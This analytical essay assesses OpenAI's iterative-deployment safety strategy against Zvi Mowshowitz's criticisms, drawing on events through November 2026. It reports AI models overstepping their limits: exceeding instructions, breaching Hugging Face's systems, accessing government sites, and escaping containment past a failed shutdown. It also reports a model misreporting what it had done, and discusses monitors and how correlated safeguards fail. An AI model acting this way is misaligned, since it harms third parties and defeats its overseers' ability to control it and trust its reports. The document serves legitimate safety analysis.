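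OpenAI did not state this assumption, but its document gives some grounds for inferring it. OpenAI wrote that access to AGI "will determine economic success", and worried about inequality and about authoritarian states pulling ahead. These concerns make most sense if people and governments still compete for wealth and wealth still matters. Mowshowitz was less careful on The Cognitive Revolution, where he described "the OpenAI line" as talking about AGI and then acting as if nothing would change. OpenAI had predicted enormous change, though he could fairly say that it expected property, rights and human society to survive it.

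By 2026 at least one team at OpenAI was working on that question directly. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) launched the blog of the company's Strategic Futures team, which aimed to work out how free society should be "restructured to preserve individual rights and agency". That goal leaves open whether existing institutions will be enough. Ball was expressing a personal view, however, not an OpenAI position.

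Ordinary economic growth while AI improves would not settle the dispute, because Mowshowitz's claim is about systems that can replace people in most work, including the decisions people still make. As long as most processes still need people, people limit how much faster those processes can go. Growth figures could look ordinary until AI removed that limit, as in the ten-step job. Growth figures also measure output, not who controls it or whether basic rights survive. But Mowshowitz gave no date or level of ability at which economic normal should end, so ordinary growth in any given year could never refute him. His point that it is unsafe to assume economic normal will continue is easier to defend than a forecast that it will end.

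### Harm that OpenAI's risk categories pass over

Mowshowitz granted that OpenAI's three categories of failure technically cover everything. He took misuse to mean that a person does something bad on purpose, misalignment to mean that an AI does something bad that nobody intended, and societal disruption to mean that the result is bad even though nobody does anything directly bad. But he objected that OpenAI described the categories much more narrowly, because it assumed AI would remain a tool in an economically normal world.

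OpenAI tied misuse to laws and democratic values. Mowshowitz replied that if someone uses AI to assemble a new virus, it doesn't matter whether that is legal, and that many lawful uses could have bad side effects at a large enough scale. OpenAI's example of misalignment was an AI acting on its user's behalf with unintended consequences, but Mowshowitz objected that a misaligned AI might not be acting for any user. On societal disruption, OpenAI worried that the wrong people or governments would gain power, while Mowshowitz worried more that AIs would outcompete people altogether.

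The harm Mowshowitz most wanted OpenAI to add was the gradual transfer of decisions to AI. For example, every firm in an industry might let an AI set its prices, choose its suppliers and hire its staff, because firms that don't are losing money. After some years, no firm could take the decisions back without going bankrupt, and nobody in the industry would understand it well enough to try. The AIs would have obeyed the law and done what their owners asked, so this would be neither misuse nor misalignment as OpenAI described them. It could count as societal disruption, but OpenAI's examples of that, such as inequality and social tension, would not lead a reader to look for it.

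OpenAI's text contains a partial answer. It introduced the categories as failures visible in "today's AI systems", listed undermining human control among the dangers of misaligned AI, and said that every kind of failure could lead to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". But it described the undermining of control as something an AI does, whereas in Mowshowitz's scenario people give control away. The remedies OpenAI proposed, including remote monitoring, secure containment and reliable fail-safes, would help people who want to stop an AI, but they would not help a firm that could not afford to switch its AI off, even if it were still able to.

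## Whether releasing models makes the next one safer: the argument and the record to December 2026

OpenAI relied mainly on iterative deployment to address the dangers it foresaw. Mowshowitz accepted this "at the current margins" in March 2025, but thought it was a good policy only if the developer also used it "to figure out when to stop". He therefore disagreed with OpenAI about whether the company would notice when the next release would do more harm than good, and then withhold it.

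### When OpenAI said it would stop

OpenAI had named such a condition two years earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It wrote that it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. The harms it had in mind were helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and "accelerating an unsafe race". It wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, declare a model safe to release, or withdraw one already in use. It also thought the most advanced projects might have to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models.

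The 2025 document was weaker on this point because it did not say when OpenAI would stop training a model, and it no longer mentioned a race. The responses it listed for unacceptable risks, such as restricting access to a model, were all ways of continuing more carefully. It referred readers to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for deployment criteria, so the lack of a stopping point in the document doesn't show that OpenAI had no limits. Mowshowitz asked developers to look for the stopping point but also did not describe how they would recognize it.

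In Nolan's report for Fortune, Robert Trager said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, because some new systems might differ significantly from those already in use. People can learn less about a new system from an old one when the two differ more. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity, added that a gradual rollout may expose the world to harmful abilities before anyone has fully dealt with them.

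### Why closed deployment can be bolder

Mowshowitz thought it would be strange to respond to serious doubts about a model's safety by deploying it anyway, especially if the developer couldn't undo the deployment. So he would let a developer move faster with a closed deployment than with an open one. A company that publishes the weights has to judge the model's safety correctly the first time, including the safety of every modified version that other people might make. OpenAI accepted much of this, writing that anyone sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious party could modify them.

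However, closed deployment is only partly reversible. The developer can withdraw the model but cannot undo what it has already done. This matters more for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, than it did when models only wrote text for a person to read. Mowshowitz mentioned the extreme case, a deployment so powerful that the developer might be unable to undo it, for example because the model had escaped the developer's control.

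### The business case and the effects of ChatGPT

Mowshowitz called himself "both sympathetic and cynical" about OpenAI's reasons for iterative deployment. He regarded it as mainly a business decision, at OpenAI as at every other laboratory, and considered it "essentially a coincidence" that the safety case favored the same decision in 2025. If he was right, OpenAI's record up to then gave little indication of what it would do when safety and revenue conflicted.

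Mowshowitz also disputed OpenAI's account of the 2022 release of ChatGPT. OpenAI had called the release a "Rorschach test" because people who expected AGI to arrive in a jump saw a setback for safety, while people who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn. Mowshowitz replied that the main effects had little to do with either expectation. He called ChatGPT a "starting gun" for interest in language models and spending on them, and said it brought OpenAI capital and attention and helped turn it into a product company. He left open whether this was good on balance. He added that a release can help other developers copy a model or learn from it, and can set a precedent for releasing models as soon as they are ready.

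This is one of his better points, because in 2023 OpenAI itself listed an unsafe race among the possible downsides of deployment. A release may teach a developer how to make the next system safer, but it may also make that system arrive sooner. Suppose the lessons save six months of safety work, but the investment that the release attracts brings the next model forward by a year. The developer then has less time to prepare than if it had waited. Both effects are hard to estimate for ChatGPT. OpenAI could answer that the investment also paid for safety research and that the attention ChatGPT drew gave governments an early warning, but in its 2025 document it weighed only what it learns from releases.

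### Safeguards that fail together

OpenAI planned to catch the mistakes that remained through defense in depth, stacking safeguards so that all of them would have to fail before harm occurred. Mowshowitz thought this was almost always worth doing, but he feared that "in a crisis, all relevant correlations go to 1". If safety training failed and the model did not do what its developer wanted, four safeguards on his list would remain: testing, controls that act while the model is running, monitoring, and investigation and enforcement. He argued that the skills that got a model past one would mostly get it past the others.

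Suppose each of the four safeguards misses 10 percent of failures. Only 1 failure in 10,000 gets past all four if they miss failures independently, but 1 in 10 does if they always miss the same ones, which makes four safeguards no better than one. Mowshowitz expected something close to 1 in 10 when the stakes were high. He advised counting the four layers as "maybe one effective 'reroll'", meaning one second chance.

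Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss removes most of the benefit of using several. In the table, some failures defeat all four safeguards at once. For the rest, one safeguard missing a failure doesn't make the others any more likely to miss it.

| Share of failures that defeat all four at once | Share that gets past all four |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 percent | About 1 in 900 |
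| 1 percent | About 1 in 100 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 10 |

Each safeguard misses 10 percent of failures in every row, so a developer that tested them one at a time couldn't tell which row applied. OpenAI wrote that it also tested its defenses end to end, which can reveal failures that several safeguards miss, but only if testers manage to provoke them. Mowshowitz expected testing to become less reliable once training had failed. He conceded that layers of safeguards still help against human misuse and against strange but non-malicious failures, where a developer can fail early and recover.

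### Open weights in 2025 and a paused model in 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had called for this kind of check in March, and it shows that the company took the permanence of an open release seriously. But its confidence came from that earlier test, and because it could not recall the copies, anything it learned after the release could influence only its next decision.

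A better test of iterative deployment came the following year, with a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described a system that could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, the model sometimes pursued its tasks beyond the limits set for it, in ways that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole piece of work and can interrupt it. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

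OpenAI took the episode as support for iterative deployment, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. The episode does support that claim, because a company relying on its tests alone would have missed these faults, and OpenAI found them while few people were using the model. It is harder to judge how much the new safeguards helped. OpenAI replayed a small number of the earlier situations and found that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but it acknowledged that the model would not necessarily behave the same way in a replay.

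The deployment was also much narrower than the policy OpenAI had defended in 2025, which included giving society time to adapt and putting the benefits of AI into people's hands. It was closer to what Nolan called staged deployment, in which a small group of internal testers uses a model before a wider release. Nolan noted that this was missing from the 2025 document. The July report is good evidence for closed, limited use, but not for the claim that releasing a model to the public makes the next one safer.

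It also supports Mowshowitz's warning about phase changes. OpenAI had designed its tests and many of its controls for models that worked for shorter periods, so a more persistent model exposed a weakness that several safeguards shared. Four layers that share a weakness give less protection than four independent ones. Even internal use had effects that OpenAI couldn't reverse. The model published one research result outside the company against instructions, and by the time OpenAI withdrew the result, other people had already used the method in record-setting entries to a public contest. The harm was trivial, but withdrawing the model would not have undone it.

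### The pauses of August and September 2026

That summer, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, the AI software company, even though OpenAI had kept the model's weights private. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn, cited the breach as evidence against the company's method. The breach counts against OpenAI more heavily than the July report does because it affected another organization.

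In August, OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment, Heath (2026) reported in Time in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. This was a stronger response than any listed in the 2025 document, because OpenAI stopped making a system rather than only limiting who could use one.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then said that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need for protection against other AI. In the same passage, which Willison quoted on 7 September, Pachocki said that defense would be a primary focus of OpenAI's deployment. Unlike the argument OpenAI made in 2025, this one does not depend on a developer learning anything from releasing models. The aim is to have a strong defender in place before a strong attacker appears.

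The argument depends on the defender being aligned, which OpenAI's incidents had put in doubt. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems were OpenAI's own. Any developer can also use the argument to justify keeping up with the others. Pachocki seems to have seen this danger, since he added that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) took his remarks as a sign that the company wanted a slowdown. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had raised at a staff meeting the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

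Later in September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked the pause to a separate incident on 20 September, in which a research model left a restricted training environment and the shutdown mechanism failed.

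Robinson described what appears to be the same event. According to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he wrote that the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and that someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. This falls between the two cases in the defense-in-depth calculation, because containment and automatic shutdown failed but monitoring worked and a person was able to act on the alarm. In Mowshowitz's worst case, the model would have evaded the monitor too. Two and a half hours might still have been too long to stop a faster or more persistent model.

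### The release OpenAI halted

On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than the previous model on two measures of alignment: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead without asking permission. Zeff wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release to work on the safety of later models, while Beaumont described a delay. In both accounts, OpenAI held the model back before any customer had used it.

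This is the best evidence that OpenAI could meet Mowshowitz's condition. It found a reason to stop and did so, even though it could have sold the model. But the reason came from internal testing, so the decision is little evidence about learning from public use. If OpenAI developed the tests in response to the failures it had described in July, then experience with one model did help it judge another, as it had said it would.

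The result is also evidence against the hope that alignment will improve as models become more capable. Mowshowitz had predicted that many trends in AI behavior would reverse once models became capable enough. One model getting worse on two measures is far from proof of a general reversal, and a fault in how OpenAI trained it could explain the result. But it shows that a developer can't assume the next model will behave at least as well as the last.

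The events of September also bear on the business motive. OpenAI later said that its pause in training and testing had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If so, the company chose safety over business when the two conflicted, which Mowshowitz had doubted it would do. But the pause may have hurt OpenAI less than that suggests. Siddiqui reported that the company was already so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so it had less to lose by training fewer models. It was also under public pressure after a series of embarrassing disclosures.

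### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson's resignation became public at the start of October, with an essay in The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). 华尔街见闻 reports that he had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches.

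Bot Mutiny quotes Robinson, who wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, "which it calls 'iterative deployment'". The company looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI answered that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

The first part of the argument is true of any method of learning from mistakes, including the one that made flying safe. Aviation authorities investigate crashes and change the rules afterwards, which works because even a terrible crash leaves people able to learn from it. Robinson's second claim is therefore the important one. If failures keep growing, one will eventually be too large to recover from, and a developer that waits for it will not be able to make a safer next version. Mowshowitz's demand that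 developers find out when to stop rests on the same reasoning.

Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow the layered protections and slow planning of nuclear plants and busy airports. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it drew on the layered approaches of aerospace and nuclear power, but Robinson said that in three and a half years he had not knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted developers to hold off on building significantly stronger models until they know how to ensure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching. Mowshowitz did not go that far in March 2025, when he still thought the benefits of releasing new models outweighed the risks.

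### OpenAI's call for limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They also proposed requiring a laboratory to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each new capability threshold. Constantin reported that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

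Under the second principle, a developer should show that it has adequate safeguards before moving on. In 2025, OpenAI had presented deployment as the way to learn how to make the next system safe. The proposal would also put the burden of proof on the developer, after Miles Brundage objected in 2025 that OpenAI seemed to put it on people who urged caution. It revives the idea from 2023 of public standards for when to stop.

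The explanation of the first principle resembles one of Mowshowitz's main arguments. In a passage quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Mowshowitz also feared that people could lose control of aligned AI, but because of competition rather than a gap in understanding. OpenAI addressed competition differently, arguing that the rules had to be shared so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind.

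The proposal lacks the details that would make it a stopping rule. Constantin noted that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive of the second principle, which would block progress if a developer could not show adequate safeguards, but it is fair in that the proposal would have prevented nothing on the day it appeared.

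OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which it had also used to show GPT-2's advance in 2019. Different laboratories could report perplexity, but it doesn't measure whether a model is honest or stays within its instructions, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults in both. Lower perplexity means a more capable model, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, but a model above that minimum could still be unsafe to release.

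A limit on capability also does not settle how quickly developers may approach it. Reece contrasted OpenAI's proposal with one that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the same day. Amodei was more concerned with speed, and committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Two weeks is very little time to find faults like those OpenAI discovered in its long-running model. But if the case for iterative deployment is that people learn from one system before the next arrives, iterative deployment needs some limit on speed as well as on capability.
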